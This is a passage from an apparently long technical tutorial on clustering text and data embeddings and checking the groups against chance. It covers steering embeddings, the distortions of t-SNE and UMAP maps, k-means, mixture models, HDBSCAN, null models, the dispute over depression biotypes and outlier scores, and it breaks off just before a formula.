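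On a mixture of newspaper articles and bill summaries, erasing the source from the embeddings brought the clusters closer to 21 hand-labelled policy topics for all ten models. The best model's adjusted Rand index rose from 0.17 to 0.33, though the clusters still matched the topics only loosely. Erasing language improved searches across languages much more. Given a summary of a Swiss court case in German or French, one model ranked the same case in the other language first 18% of the time before erasure and 75% of the time afterwards.

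Erasure can't remove a nuisance variable that nobody has recorded. It also failed to help with a set of news articles from dozens of sources, many of which supplied only a few articles each. It can also remove information the analyst needs. For example, if a chatbot refuses more requests in Portuguese than in English, erasing language makes that difference harder to find. It seems sensible to keep the original clustering too, and to compare the model's behaviour across the values of any erased variable.

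A second remedy is to have a language model rewrite each text to contain only the aspect of interest, then embed the rewritten version. Clio similarly embeds summaries of conversations. Pang-Naylor and colleagues tried both this kind of rewriting and one that removed the dominant aspect. They also tried a third remedy, putting a short instruction before the unchanged text, such as a request to identify the sentiment. This works only with embedding models whose training included instructions. An older model without that training scored 0.00 on tone with or without the instruction.

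| V-measure | Customer messages: topic | Customer messages: tone | Programming questions: language | Programming questions: intent | Reddit posts: forum | Reddit posts: type of remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Instruction added | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Keep only the wanted aspect | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
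| Remove the dominant aspect | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

With either kind of rewriting, or with a one-line instruction, the customer messages clustered almost entirely by tone instead of topic. The other collections were harder to change. Questions about code kept clustering by programming language until the rewriting removed the language, probably because such questions mention it throughout. Improving accuracy on one aspect also tends to reduce it on the other, so an analyst interested in both topic and tone should make two clusterings.

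Rewriting every text takes one language model call per text. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, reduced the number of calls by working from a sample. A language model summarises 3,000 texts with a question in mind, such as which country a news story is about. The method embeds and clusters the summaries, then the language model names the clusters and assigns each sampled text to one. The method then trains a small linear model to move the embeddings of texts in the same named cluster closer together, and the analyst can apply this model to the stored embeddings of the whole collection. For news stories with known topics and countries, this raised the V-measure of one embedding model from 0.53 to 0.74. Leaving out the summaries lowered the average score on three test collections from 74.2 to 56.6, so much of the benefit came from focusing on one aspect before clustering.

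Training an embedding model to follow grouping instructions can go further. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on products with known attributes. The same two cups counted as a match when the instruction was to group by material and as a mismatch when it was to group by colour. The trained model scored 0.95 on attribute tasks in product categories it had not seen in training. Its score for recovering the categories themselves fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but mixing general examples into the training raised it to 0.97 with little loss on the attribute tasks. The model also improved on images of playing cards and simple computer-drawn scenes. It responded less reliably to a change of instruction on a set of natural photographs, so an analyst with a new kind of data should check that the groups change when the instruction does.

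Other systems rely mainly on a language model to form the groups. *ClusterFusion* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings only to help select and arrange a subset of the texts. A language model then proposes topics from that subset and assigns each text to one. The user can add preferences and background knowledge. *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write an explicit criterion for each group, which brings the group much closer to a hypothesis. On a set of hostile social media posts, a standard method based on embeddings produced the topic "women, power, female", while *Concept Induction* produced "Dismissal of women's concerns", with a question for deciding whether a post belongs.

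Analysts cluster partly to find groups they had not thought of, and steering limits this, since a clustering by tone will mostly reveal differences in tone. The analyst can name an aspect without listing the groups, though, which leaves room for unexpected groups within that aspect. Pang-Naylor and colleagues found that adding the names of the possible groups to the instruction helped with the customer messages but not with the other two collections. Even so, running only steered clusterings would be a mistake. An analyst who has correct answers can also add the model's errors to the embedding, which steers the clusters towards cases that the model gets wrong.

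### Reading a two-dimensional map

Analysts usually reduce embeddings to two dimensions to view them on a screen. The oldest common method, *principal component analysis* (PCA), finds the direction in which the cases vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. A plot of the first two components shows as much of the total variance as any flat projection can. Large distances contribute most to variance, so the plot tends to preserve the overall layout of the data.

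The directions with the most variance may not be the ones that separate clusters. Suppose one variable varies smoothly with a standard deviation of 10, and a second, unrelated variable takes only the values −1 and 1, which mark two distinct groups. The first principal component is then the smooth variable, which has about 99% of the variance but doesn't separate the groups. So overlap in a PCA plot isn't good evidence that groups overlap in the full data. The plot is still useful for spotting a dominant nuisance variable. When Fan and colleagues plotted German and French court summaries, the first component separated the two languages almost perfectly. Across their collections of matched documents, erasure helped more where the first component accounted for more of the variance.

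Two newer methods, *t-SNE* and *UMAP*, try to keep each case near its closest neighbours. *FUnc-SNE* (2025) describes them as giving up the largest structures in the data in order to show finer clusters. For each case i, t-SNE turns the distances d(i, j) to all other cases into probabilities of being a neighbour:

p(j | i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2s²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i, k)² / 2s²)

The sum runs over every case k other than i. The algorithm sets the width s separately for each case so that all cases have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The analyst chooses this number, called the *perplexity*. The algorithm then places the cases on a flat map and gives each pair a similarity proportional to 1 / (1 + D²), where D is their distance on the map. It moves the points until the similarities on the map match the neighbour probabilities as closely as it can. It penalises separating close neighbours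 much more than putting two distant groups at the wrong distance from each other. UMAP also arranges the points by pulling neighbours together and pushing others apart. According to the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), UMAP's pull is stronger, so its clusters look tighter.

The size of a cluster on these maps means little, because the width s grows where cases are sparse, so a loose group and a dense one can look alike. *Sailing in high-dimensional spaces* (2024) notes that two clusters of very different sizes can fill the same area. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) adds that the clusters' relative positions need not match the original data either.

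The empty space between clusters in a t-SNE map can't show how well separated the clusters are, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. Their argument starts by adding the same constant C to every squared distance. This multiplies every term on the top and bottom of the formula for p by exp(−C / 2s²), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same, and so does the set of maps that t-SNE can produce.

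Suppose that cases in the same group are all 1 unit apart and cases in different groups are 3 units apart. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 to each makes them 1,001 and 1,009, so the distances become about 31.64 and 31.76. The distance between groups was three times the distance within them, and is now less than half a percent larger. The *silhouette score*, which compares each case's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one, falls from 0.67 to 0.004. The t-SNE map can still show the same two separate clusters.

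Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor for real genetic data on 2,638 cells, and its map was almost indistinguishable from the original's. In another test, they took 200 points that were all equally far apart and made deliberately chosen changes of no more than about 1% to the squared distances. The resulting maps looked completely different from one another. Bergam and colleagues also found that cases far from all the others often landed inside a cluster on the map.

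Tests on ordinary data have found distortions too. *EmbedOR* (2025) reports that UMAP maps of 25,000 images of handwritten digits or clothes placed some images far apart that were close together in the original data. Bergam and colleagues also cite Chari and Pachter (2023), who found heavy distortion in maps of single-cell data and concluded that t-SNE and UMAP are unreliable for exploratory analysis.

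Defenders of these methods reply that no flat map could preserve the distances. In high-dimensional data, distances tend to be nearly equal, and a plane cannot hold many points that are all about equally far apart. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* argues that a method which tries to keep every distance often produces a useless picture, while one that keeps neighbours together can still be informative. Earlier mathematical work supports part of this defence by proving that t-SNE displays groups as separate clusters if they are far enough apart in the data. The impostor dataset is also consistent with the defence, because it keeps every case's neighbours in the same order.

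The maps' defenders and critics are mostly making different claims. The defenders have a good case for using the maps to browse, since cases that sit together are often worth reading together. The critics are right that an isolated group of points on a map is weak evidence of a separate group in the data. The analyst should check any apparent gap against distances in the original space. The analyst can also measure local distortion by dividing the average distance between neighbouring cases on the map by their average distance in the original data. *FADEx* (2026) proposes a related measure that shows where a map has shrunk or stretched a neighbourhood.

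Reducing the dimensions of embeddings can distort the clusters as well as the plot. Lam and colleagues describe how popular software for finding topics in text reduces the embeddings' dimensions before clustering them. An analyst who uses such software should also cluster the full embeddings and see which groups change.

### Comparing several representations

No representation is neutral, so it is reasonable to cluster the data under two or three defensible ones and record which groups persist across them. For 10,000 requests to a chatbot, these might be a general embedding, the same embedding with information about the language of the request removed, and an embedding of a one-line summary of what the user wants done. For a table of numbers, one could compare results from standardised and unstandardised variables, or from Euclidean and Manhattan distance.

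To check whether a group persists, the analyst can find its best match in each of the other clusterings and calculate their overlap, which is the number of cases the two clusters share divided by the number that belong to at least one. Suppose a cluster of 400 requests best matches one of 450, and they share 340. The overlap is 340 / (400 + 450 − 340), or 0.67. Two unrelated clusters of these sizes would share about 18 requests, an overlap of 0.02. Picking the best match out of many raises the overlap expected by chance somewhat, but it stays far below 0.67.

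A group that persists across representations is worth reading first because it doesn't depend on one particular choice. It may still reflect a bias common to all the representations, especially if the embeddings come from models with similar training. A group that appears in only one representation may also be real, like the rude customers, who formed a group only when the embedding focused on tone. The analyst should keep such a group and record which representation produced it, because that is often the best clue to what its members have in common.

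It is best to choose the representations before looking at how the model behaves in each cluster. If an analyst tries twenty and keeps the one that shows the most striking difference in refusals between clusters, that difference is probably partly due to chance.

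## Forming the groups and checking them against chance

After choosing a representation and a distance, the analyst needs an algorithm to form the groups. K-means, Gaussian mixtures, agglomerative clustering and HDBSCAN each define a group differently. Any of them can return groups from data that contain none, so the analyst has to check whether chance could have produced the result.

### K-means

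K-means treats a group as a compact ball of cases around a centre. With K clusters, the sum of squared distances that it tries to minimise is

W = Σₖ Σ ‖x − mₖ‖²

The inner sum runs over the cases x in cluster k, and mₖ is their mean. The usual algorithm is a short loop:

1. Pick K starting centres, for example K random cases.
2. Assign every case to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the cases assigned to it.
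4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no case changes cluster.

Suppose the data are 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12, K is 2, and the starting centres are 1 and 2. In the first round only the value 1 goes to the first centre, and the second centre moves to 7.6, the mean of the rest. In the second round 2 and 3 switch to the first centre. The centres move to 2 and 11, and nothing changes after that.

Neither step can increase W, so the loop always stops, but it can stop at a poor grouping. For example, four cases might lie at the corners of a rectangle 3 units wide and 1 unit high. If the starting centres are the midpoints of the top and bottom edges, k-means pairs the two top corners and the two bottom corners and stops immediately, with W = 9. Pairing the two left corners and the two right corners would give W = 1. Analysts therefore run k-means from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest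 W.

### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture model treats a group as a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre, size and direction of stretch. It describes the density of the whole dataset as a weighted sum of K such clouds, or components:

f(x) = w₁N(x; m₁, S₁) + … + w_K N(x; m_K, S_K)

Here N is the normal density, wₖ is the share of cases in component k, mₖ is its centre and Sₖ is its covariance matrix, which records its spread in every direction. The fitting algorithm, *expectation-maximisation*, resembles the k-means loop but uses partial membership. It first computes the probability that each case came from each component:

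P(k | x) = wₖN(x; mₖ, Sₖ) / f(x)

It then recalculates each component's share, centre and covariance, weighting every case by its probability, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

A mixture model that allows groups to have different widths can assign a case to a different group than k-means would. Suppose two equally common components have centres at 0 and 4 and standard deviations of 1 and 3. A case at −4 is closer to the centre at 0, so k-means would assign it to that component. But it is four standard deviations from that centre and only 2.7 from the other, and the mixture model gives a 97% probability that it came from the wider component.

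To choose the number of components, analysts often use the *Bayesian information criterion*:

BIC = q × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, q is the number of parameters estimated, and n is the number of cases. A lower value is better, so an extra component has to improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for its extra parameters. The analyst can use this to compare a model with several components to a model with just one. But a single group with a skewed shape may need two or three bell-shaped components, so components don't always correspond to groups.

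Mixture models are also better suited to tables with a few variables than to raw embeddings, because with embeddings of 768 numbers, each unrestricted covariance matrix has 295,296 separate entries to estimate.

### Agglomerative clustering

Single linkage, the method in Kleinberg's examples, is one kind of agglomerative clustering. All kinds repeatedly merge the two closest clusters. If the merging continues until only one cluster remains, the result is a tree, and the height at which the analyst cuts it determines the number of clusters. What counts as a group depends on the *linkage*, the rule for measuring the distance between two clusters.

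| Linkage | Distance between clusters A and B | Typical groups |
|---|---|---|
| Single | Between their nearest members | Chains of any shape |
| Complete | Between their furthest members | Compact, with a limited diameter |
| Average | Average over all pairs, one from each | Between those two extremes |
| Ward | Increase in W if they merge | Compact, as in k-means |

Single linkage can follow a long, curved group, but a few stray cases between two groups are enough to join them. Ward's method uses the same objective as k-means, so Hennig (2021) left it out of *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* as just another way to optimise it. Its distance is

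(n_A × n_B) / (n_A + n_B) × ‖m_A − m_B‖²

where n_A and n_B are the sizes of the clusters. This formula makes it cheap to absorb a lone case. Merging two clusters of 100 whose centres are 1 unit apart costs 50, while merging one of them with a single case 5 units away costs only 24.8. Ward's method would therefore attach the distant case first, where it could easily go unnoticed.

### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN treats a group as a region where cases lie close together, separated from other groups by sparser space. An older, related method, DBSCAN, requires the analyst to set one distance that defines "close" for the whole dataset, which works badly when some groups are denser than others. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (McInnes and Healy, 2017) describes how HDBSCAN avoids this by considering all distances at once.

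1. For each case, find its *core distance* κ, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. Cases in sparse regions have large core distances.
2. Replace the distance between every two cases with their *mutual reachability distance*, max{κ(a), κ(b), d(a, b)}.
3. Build a single-linkage tree from the new distances.
4. Simplify the tree. When a branch splits and one part has fewer than m cases, treat those cases as dropping out of the cluster. Count a split as real only if both parts have at least m.
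5. Score each remaining cluster by how long it persists, and keep the set of non-overlapping clusters with the highest total.

The second step makes single linkage less sensitive to stray cases. Suppose two dense groups are 4 units apart and a lone case sits halfway between them. Ordinary single linkage joins the groups at a distance of 2, through the lone case. If that case's k-th nearest neighbour is 3 units away, its mutual reachability distance to every other case is at least 3, so the groups stay separate at distances below 3.

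For the final step, HDBSCAN works with λ = 1 / distance, which rises as the density required of a cluster rises:

persistence(C) = Σ (λ at which x leaves C − λ at which C appears)

The sum runs over the cases x in C. Suppose a cluster of 100 cases appears at a distance of 2 (λ = 0.5) and splits into clusters of 60 and 40 at a distance of 1 (λ = 1). Its persistence is 100 × 0.5 = 50. If members of the two smaller clusters drop out at λ = 2 on average, the total persistence of those clusters is 100 × 1 = 100, and HDBSCAN keeps them instead of the larger one. If the members drop out at λ = 1.25 on average, the total is only 100 × 0.25 = 25, and HDBSCAN keeps the larger cluster.

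Cases that belong to none of the selected clusters stay unassigned, and they are often worth examining as possible outliers.

### Which method suits exploration

*Comparing Python Clustering Algorithms*, a page in the hdbscan documentation, sets four requirements for an algorithm meant for exploration. It should leave a case out rather than force it into a wrong group. An analyst who knows little about the data should be able to choose its settings. Its clusters should stay roughly the same with a new random start, a new sample or slightly different settings. It should also handle large datasets. The table applies these requirements to all four methods, including Gaussian mixtures, which the page doesn't rate.

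| | Leaves cases out? | Main setting | Same result if run again? | Large datasets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | No | Number of clusters | Not always | Yes |
| Gaussian mixtures | No, but gives probabilities | Number of components | Not always | With few variables |
| Agglomerative | No | Linkage and where to cut the tree | Yes | Difficult, as most versions need every pairwise distance |
| HDBSCAN | Yes | Smallest cluster of interest | Yes | Usually, with few variables |

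The reason for the first demand is that a wrong group gives the analyst a false intuition, which can be worse than no group at all. McInnes and Healy similarly want an algorithm to fail informatively. If the data contain no clear groups, its output should show this.

HDBSCAN's main setting, the minimum cluster size, also suits exploration, because it is easier to decide to ignore groups of fewer than 30 requests than to decide that there are 14 kinds of request. The number of neighbours, k, is harder to choose, and hdbscan calls this the algorithm's biggest weakness.

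However, these sources favour their own method. The page belongs to the software library that implements HDBSCAN, and it tests the algorithms on a single two-dimensional dataset that its author built to be difficult. McInnes and Healy call their accelerated version "the default choice for density based clustering". Hennig warns that comparisons by a method's developers are not objective evidence of its quality. His comparison covers nine methods on 42 real datasets, but he left out density-based methods because they don't let the user fix the number of clusters and often leave cases unassigned. It therefore can't show whether HDBSCAN is better.

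The argument for leaving doubtful cases out of the groups seems sound, but the evidence that HDBSCAN beats the alternatives on text or image embeddings is weaker. Distances between points in high-dimensional data are nearly equal, which makes dense regions hard to detect. HDBSCAN may therefore leave much of the data unassigned unless the analyst first reduces the number of dimensions, which introduces distortions.

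For a large collection of embeddings, it is reasonable to start with k-means, using many clusters, and then group the cluster centres with agglomerative clustering. This is fast, and the resulting tree shows which small clusters lie close together. HDBSCAN is a good second method when the analyst expects a few tight groups in a diffuse background, such as near-identical spam requests among ordinary ones. Gaussian mixtures suit a table with a few variables and overlapping groups. Agglomerative clustering alone works well for a few thousand cases.

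### Groups from data without groups

Suppose an analyst measures one variable on many cases, and its values follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The distribution has a single peak and no gap, so there are no groups to find. K-means with K = 2 still returns two clusters. It cuts the data at zero, and the cluster means are

±√(2/π) ≈ ±0.80.

The variance within the clusters is 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36, so the split has removed 64% of the variance. The cluster means are 1.6 standard deviations apart. An ordinary significance test would find this difference highly significant, but only because k-means put the low values in one cluster and the high values in the other.

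An arbitrary split can still suggest a correct hypothesis. If the clusters split prompts by length, and a model refuses longer prompts more often, the refusal rate will differ between the clusters. That difference would correctly suggest that refusals increase with length, but it would be wrong to infer that there are two kinds of prompt.

### Silhouette

The silhouette score of a case is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

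Here a is the average distance from the case to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A silhouette near 1 means the case fits its cluster well, 0 means it is on the border between two clusters, and a negative value means it is closer on average to another cluster. Analysts often try several numbers of clusters and choose the one with the highest average silhouette.

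For the split normal distribution, the average silhouette is about 0.55. A common rule of thumb is that anything above 0.5 is a sign of reasonable structure, so this split of featureless data would pass. The silhouette also can't show that a single group fits best, because b is undefined when there is only one cluster. A long, curved group that is clearly separate from the rest can get a low score, because large distances within a cluster lower the silhouette. Individual silhouettes remain useful for finding borderline cases to read.

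### Gap statistic

The gap statistic compares W with its value in reference data that have no groups, usually points spread evenly over the range of the real data:

Gap(K) = average log(W_K) in the reference data − log(W_K) in the real data

The analyst computes the gap statistic for K = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and chooses the smallest K whose gap is at least the gap for K + 1 minus a margin for sampling error. The analyst can choose K = 1 with this method, but not with the silhouette.

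For normally distributed data, the gap statistic correctly points to one group. Going from one cluster to two reduces W by 64%, so log(W) falls by 1.01. In evenly spread reference data, the same step reduces W by 75%, so log(W) falls by 1.39. The gap is therefore about 0.37 lower with two clusters than with one.

But the answer depends on the reference data. Suppose two normally distributed variables are almost perfectly correlated, so the cases form one thin diagonal streak. Splitting the streak in half still reduces W by 64%. If the reference points fill the whole square around the streak, the best split of the square reduces W by only 37.5%, and log(W) by 0.47. The gap now rises by 0.54, which wrongly favours two groups over one. Aligning the reference data with the principal components of the real data corrects the error in this example. In general, a high gap shows that the real data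 differ from the reference data, and separate groups are only one possible reason.

### Agreement across resamples

*Stability* is the degree to which a clustering stays the same when the data, random start or settings change slightly. To measure it, the analyst can draw two random samples, each with 80% of the cases, cluster them separately, and measure how well the two clusterings agree on the cases that appear in both. The analyst can repeat this 100 times and average the agreement.

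The usual measure of agreement is the adjusted Rand index, which works by counting pairs of cases. Let S be the number of pairs that both clusterings put together, A the number that the first puts together, B the number that the second puts together, and N the number of all pairs. By chance, the clusterings would share about E = A × B / N pairs. Then

adjusted Rand index = (S − E) / ((A + B) / 2 − E).

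For example, suppose two clusterings each divide 100 cases into halves and agree on 90 of the cases. Then S = 2,000, A = B = 2,450, N = 4,950 and E ≈ 1,213, which gives an index of 0.64. The index is much lower than 90% because it discounts the agreement expected by chance.

Low stability is a good reason to distrust a clustering, or at least its number of clusters. High stability is weaker evidence in a clustering's favour, because an arbitrary division can be very stable. Suppose an analyst drew two separate samples of 10,000 from a normal distribution, which doesn't have two groups, and split each in two with k-means. Both cuts would fall close to the mean, because the distribution has a definite middle. The two splits would assign fewer than 1% of cases differently on average, for an adjusted Rand index of about 0.97.

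### Comparison with a null model

A *null model* describes the data without the structure in question. For clustering, it might be a single normal distribution with the same averages, spreads and correlations as the real data. The check has four steps:

1. Run the whole analysis on the real data and record a score, such as the highest silhouette for any K from 2 to 10.
2. Draw 1,000 artificial datasets of the same size from the null model.
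3. Run the same analysis on each, including the choice of K.
4. Count how many of the artificial datasets score at least as high as the real one.

If 190 of the 1,000 artificial datasets score at least as well as the real data, the p-value is about 0.19, and the real score is unremarkable. It is easy to get step 3 wrong by trying nine values of K on the real data but only one on the artificial data, which gives the real data nine chances to score well.

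A low p-value lets you reject the null model but doesn't prove that groups exist, because skewed or curved data without groups can also score higher than data from a normal distribution. Embeddings rarely follow a normal distribution, so rejecting a normal null model is weak evidence that they contain groups. A high p-value doesn't rule out groups, since the sample may be too small to show them.

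### Four biotypes of depression

A dispute about depression shows why these checks matter. In *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016) reported that patients fall into four "biotypes" with different patterns of brain activity. They clustered 220 patients from two sites, all of whom were in an episode of depression and had not improved on at least two antidepressants.

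The researchers scanned each patient's brain at rest and measured how strongly activity in 258 brain regions rose and fell together, which gave 33,154 connectivity measurements per patient. They kept the measurements that correlated with at least one of 17 symptoms, then applied canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of brain measurements that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations of symptoms. This gave each patient two brain scores, one related to loss of pleasure and the other to anxiety.

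Drysdale and colleagues clustered the patients on these two scores with Ward's method. They settled on four clusters, containing between 20% and 34% of the patients, partly because four gave the highest *variance ratio*:

variance ratio = [B / (K − 1)] / [W / (n − K)]

B is the sum of squares between clusters, which equals the total sum of squares minus W. They also wanted each cluster to be large enough for further analysis.

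The biotypes appeared useful. When 50 patients had a second scan a few weeks later, 90% fell into the same biotype. Patients in some biotypes also responded better to transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment that applies magnetic pulses to the brain.

| Biotype | Patients treated | Improved by more than 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 82.5% |
| 2 | 16 | 25.0% |
| 3 | 41 | 61.0% |
| 4 | 27 | 29.6% |

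The paper did not compare the clustering with a null model in which patients vary continuously. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019) made that comparison in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*. They didn't have the original scans, so they repeated the method on 187 Dutch patients with depression, an anxiety disorder or both.

The method again produced high correlations between brain and symptom scores. The first two were 0.99 and 0.97, and a standard test gave p < 0.0001. But that test didn't account for the earlier selection of the 150 connectivity measurements most correlated with symptoms, out of 37,675. Dinga and colleagues shuffled the symptoms between patients, repeated both the selection and the fitting, and found that correlations this high were common even when brain and symptoms were unrelated (p = 0.64 for the first). In patients held out of the fitting, the average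 correlations were 0.07 and −0.07.

The clustering results were also consistent with chance. The variance ratio was highest for three clusters, at 109, and the best silhouette was 0.34. Dinga and colleagues' null model was a single two-dimensional normal distribution with the same covariance as the two brain scores. They repeatedly drew 187 artificial patients from it, ran the same clustering and recorded the best score. The p-values were 0.45 for the variance ratio and 0.19 for the silhouette, so neither score was unusual for data without groups.

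A rough calculation supports this. Canonical correlation analysis makes the two scores uncorrelated, so if they have equal spread, patients who don't fall into groups form a round cloud. Cutting a round, normally distributed cloud of 187 patients into three equal wedges gives a variance ratio of about 107, almost the same as the 109 Dinga and colleagues found.

They also tested stability by repeating the whole procedure with one patient left out each time, which changed the brain scores and the clusters considerably. Drysdale and colleagues had resampled their data only after selecting the measurements and computing the scores, so their test could not detect instability in those steps.

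Dinga and colleagues did not rule out biotypes in the original 220 patients, because their own patients differed in important ways and 30% were not actively depressed when scanned. Their stronger point is that the original evidence couldn't distinguish four groups from none, since the method produces a best number of clusters whether or not groups exist.

Members of the original team replied to an early version of the critique in a preprint, *Functional and Optogenetic Approaches to Discovering Stable Subtype-Specific Circuit Mechanisms in Depression* (Grosenick, Shi and colleagues, 2018). They reanalysed the original 220 patients, repeatedly fitting the method to 90% of them and testing it on the rest. The typical correlation in the held-out patients was 0.56 with 20 brain measurements but fell towards 0.1 with 190. The original study used about 178, so this result supports the charge of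 overfitting. A modified method that penalises large coefficients raised the correlation to 0.74, though this is probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the settings that did best on the held-out patients.

Grosenick and colleagues also argued that Dinga's more varied patients would weaken any link between brain and symptoms. In 184 patients chosen to resemble the Dutch group, they still found weak links for 10 of 16 symptoms. They make a good case that brain connectivity predicts symptoms to some extent. But their reply includes no test of whether patients form separate groups, and in it they call the four clusters "not the only solution".

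In *Dimensional and Categorical Solutions to Parsing Depression Heterogeneity* (Dunlop, Grosenick and colleagues, 2024), the same team applied the modified method to 328 patients scanned at one site and again found four subtypes. They also found three brain scores that correlated with symptoms in held-out patients, at 0.23 to 0.47. Some of the patients came from the original study, so this is not a fully independent replication. Their null model for the clusters shuffled symptoms between patients before computing the brain scores. That tests whether the link with symptoms matters to the clustering, but it doesn't compare four groups with one continuous cloud.

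Other researchers have divided patients differently. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* reports six biotypes among 801 patients, based on a theory of which brain circuits matter. Hannon, Jarukasemkit and colleagues (2025) applied six subtyping methods to the same 2,276 people and wrote that the field had yet to reach a consensus.

The differences in treatment response could be real even if the biotypes are arbitrary. If the chance of improving changes smoothly with the two brain scores, any division of patients by those scores will produce groups with different response rates. Dinga and colleagues argue that doctors would then do better to use the scores directly. With biotypes, a tiny change in score could put a patient in a different group and change their predicted chance of improving from 80% to 20%.

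### Choosing the number of clusters

McInnes and Healy report that choosing the number of clusters, K, in advance was very difficult in most of their applications. A popular method is to plot the within-cluster variation, W, against K and look for an "elbow", the point where adding clusters stops reducing W by much. On real data the curve often bends gradually, so two analysts may choose different elbows. The silhouette, BIC and gap statistic can suggest a range of values, but they often disagree, and none of them measures how useful the clusters will be for forming hypotheses.

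For exploration, it is better to try several numbers of clusters, such as 20, 50 and 100, and to prefer too many small clusters to too few large ones. Suppose a chatbot refuses 50% of requests of one kind and 2% of all others, and the data contain 100 requests of that kind. If all 100 are in a cluster of 2,000, the cluster's refusal rate is 4.4%, which is easy to overlook. If they are in a cluster of 150, it is 34%.

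An analyst reading samples can also correct an unnecessary split more easily than an unwanted merger. If two clusters both contain requests for cover letters, the analyst will notice after reading a sample from each. But a random sample of 20 from the cluster of 2,000 has a 36% chance of containing none of the 100 unusual requests. Clio's hierarchy uses the same approach on a larger scale.

Rates in small clusters vary more by chance, though. If every request has a 2% chance of refusal, about 6% of clusters of 20 requests will contain at least two refusals, a rate of 10% or more. Among 200 such clusters, that is about 12 false leads. The analyst should therefore decide on the smallest group worth investigating and avoid making clusters much smaller than that.

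To decide which clusters to merge, the analyst can read 15 to 20 random cases from each and describe each cluster in one line. Two neighbouring clusters can become one if the same description fits both and the analyst can't tell which cluster a new case came from. As with the choice of representation, it is best to do this before looking at how the model behaves in each cluster.

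## Examining the outliers

In the earlier example, k-means with K = 2 separated the low values 1, 2 and 3 from the high values 10, 11 and 12. Adding 100 to the data makes k-means give 100 its own cluster and merge the other six values, because W, the sum of squared distances, is far lower that way.

| Clusters | W |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 100 alone | 125.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 10, 11, 12, 100 | about 5,945 |

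Starting from the right centres doesn't help. If the centres begin at 2 and 11, the value 100 joins the second cluster and moves its centre to 33.25. The values 10, 11 and 12 are then closer to the first centre and switch to it, and the loop ends with centres at 6.5 and 100. Any extra value above about 23.7 has the same effect on the best solution.

With K = 3, k-means can recover both groups and put 100 in its own cluster, which reduces W to 4. This is another reason to use more clusters than seem necessary, although scattered outliers can each take up a centre.

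### Forcing cases in or leaving them out

K-means, Gaussian mixtures and agglomerative clustering place every case in some cluster. An outlier that isn't far enough away to get its own centre joins the nearest cluster and shifts that cluster's mean. In hdbscan's test on artificial data, k-means had the correct number of clusters but still put some very distant points into them. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) reports a similar problem with real conversations, which k-means often forced into ill-fitting clusters.

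DBSCAN and HDBSCAN leave outliers unassigned and label them "noise". *Clustering without clusters* (2026), a study of brain recordings, warns that a segment HDBSCAN labels as noise isn't necessarily a noisy recording. The label means only that the segment lies outside the clusters the algorithm selected.

Some analysts prefer to assign every case to a cluster. *Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) runs HDBSCAN and then gives each unassigned document the label of its nearest clustered neighbours. That makes sense for filing, where every document needs a category. In exploration, it hides the cases most worth reading, so the analyst should at least keep the original HDBSCAN labels in a separate column.

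An analyst who has used k-means can still look for poorly fitting cases by dividing each case's distance from its cluster's centre by the median distance in that cluster. A case 9 units from the centre of a cluster with a median distance of 2 would score 4.5.

### Scoring how isolated a case is

An unassigned label doesn't show how isolated a case is. Outlier scores do, and they let the analyst read the most isolated cases first. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000), in *LOF*, introduced the *local outlier factor*, which compares how densely cases lie around a point with how densely they lie around its neighbours. The calculation has four steps:

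1. For each case p, find its k nearest neighbours. The distance to the k-th is its *k-distance*.
2. For each neighbour o, compute the *reachability distance*, max{k-distance(o), d(p, o)}. This smooths out random differences between cases that are very close together.
3. Compute the *local reachability density*, lrd(p) = 1 / (average reachability distance from p to its k neighbours).
4. Compute LOF(p) = (average lrd of the k neighbours) / lrd(p).

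A score near 1 means the case's region is about as dense as its neighbours' regions, and a score well above 1 means it is much sparser.

Suppose the data are a loose group (0, 10, 20, 30), a tight group (100, 101, 102, 103) and a single value, 108, and k is 2. The nearest neighbours of 108 are 103 and 102, at distances of 5 and 6. Both distances exceed those neighbours' k-distances, so they are also the reachability distances, and their average is 5.5. The average is 1.5 for both 102 and 103. The local outlier factor of 108 is therefore 5.5 / 1.5, or 3.67.

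| Value | Distance to second neighbour | LOF | GLOSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 30 | 20 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10, 20 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 100, 103 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 101, 102 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 108 | 6 | 3.67 | 0.83 |

The second column shows why a score should be local. A rule that flagged cases whose second neighbour was beyond a fixed distance would flag the entire loose group before flagging 108.

The last column is a score from the HDBSCAN tree, called *GLOSH*. Ghosh, Naldi and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Parameter-free Outlier Detection using HDBSCAN\* Outlier Profiles*, give the formula:

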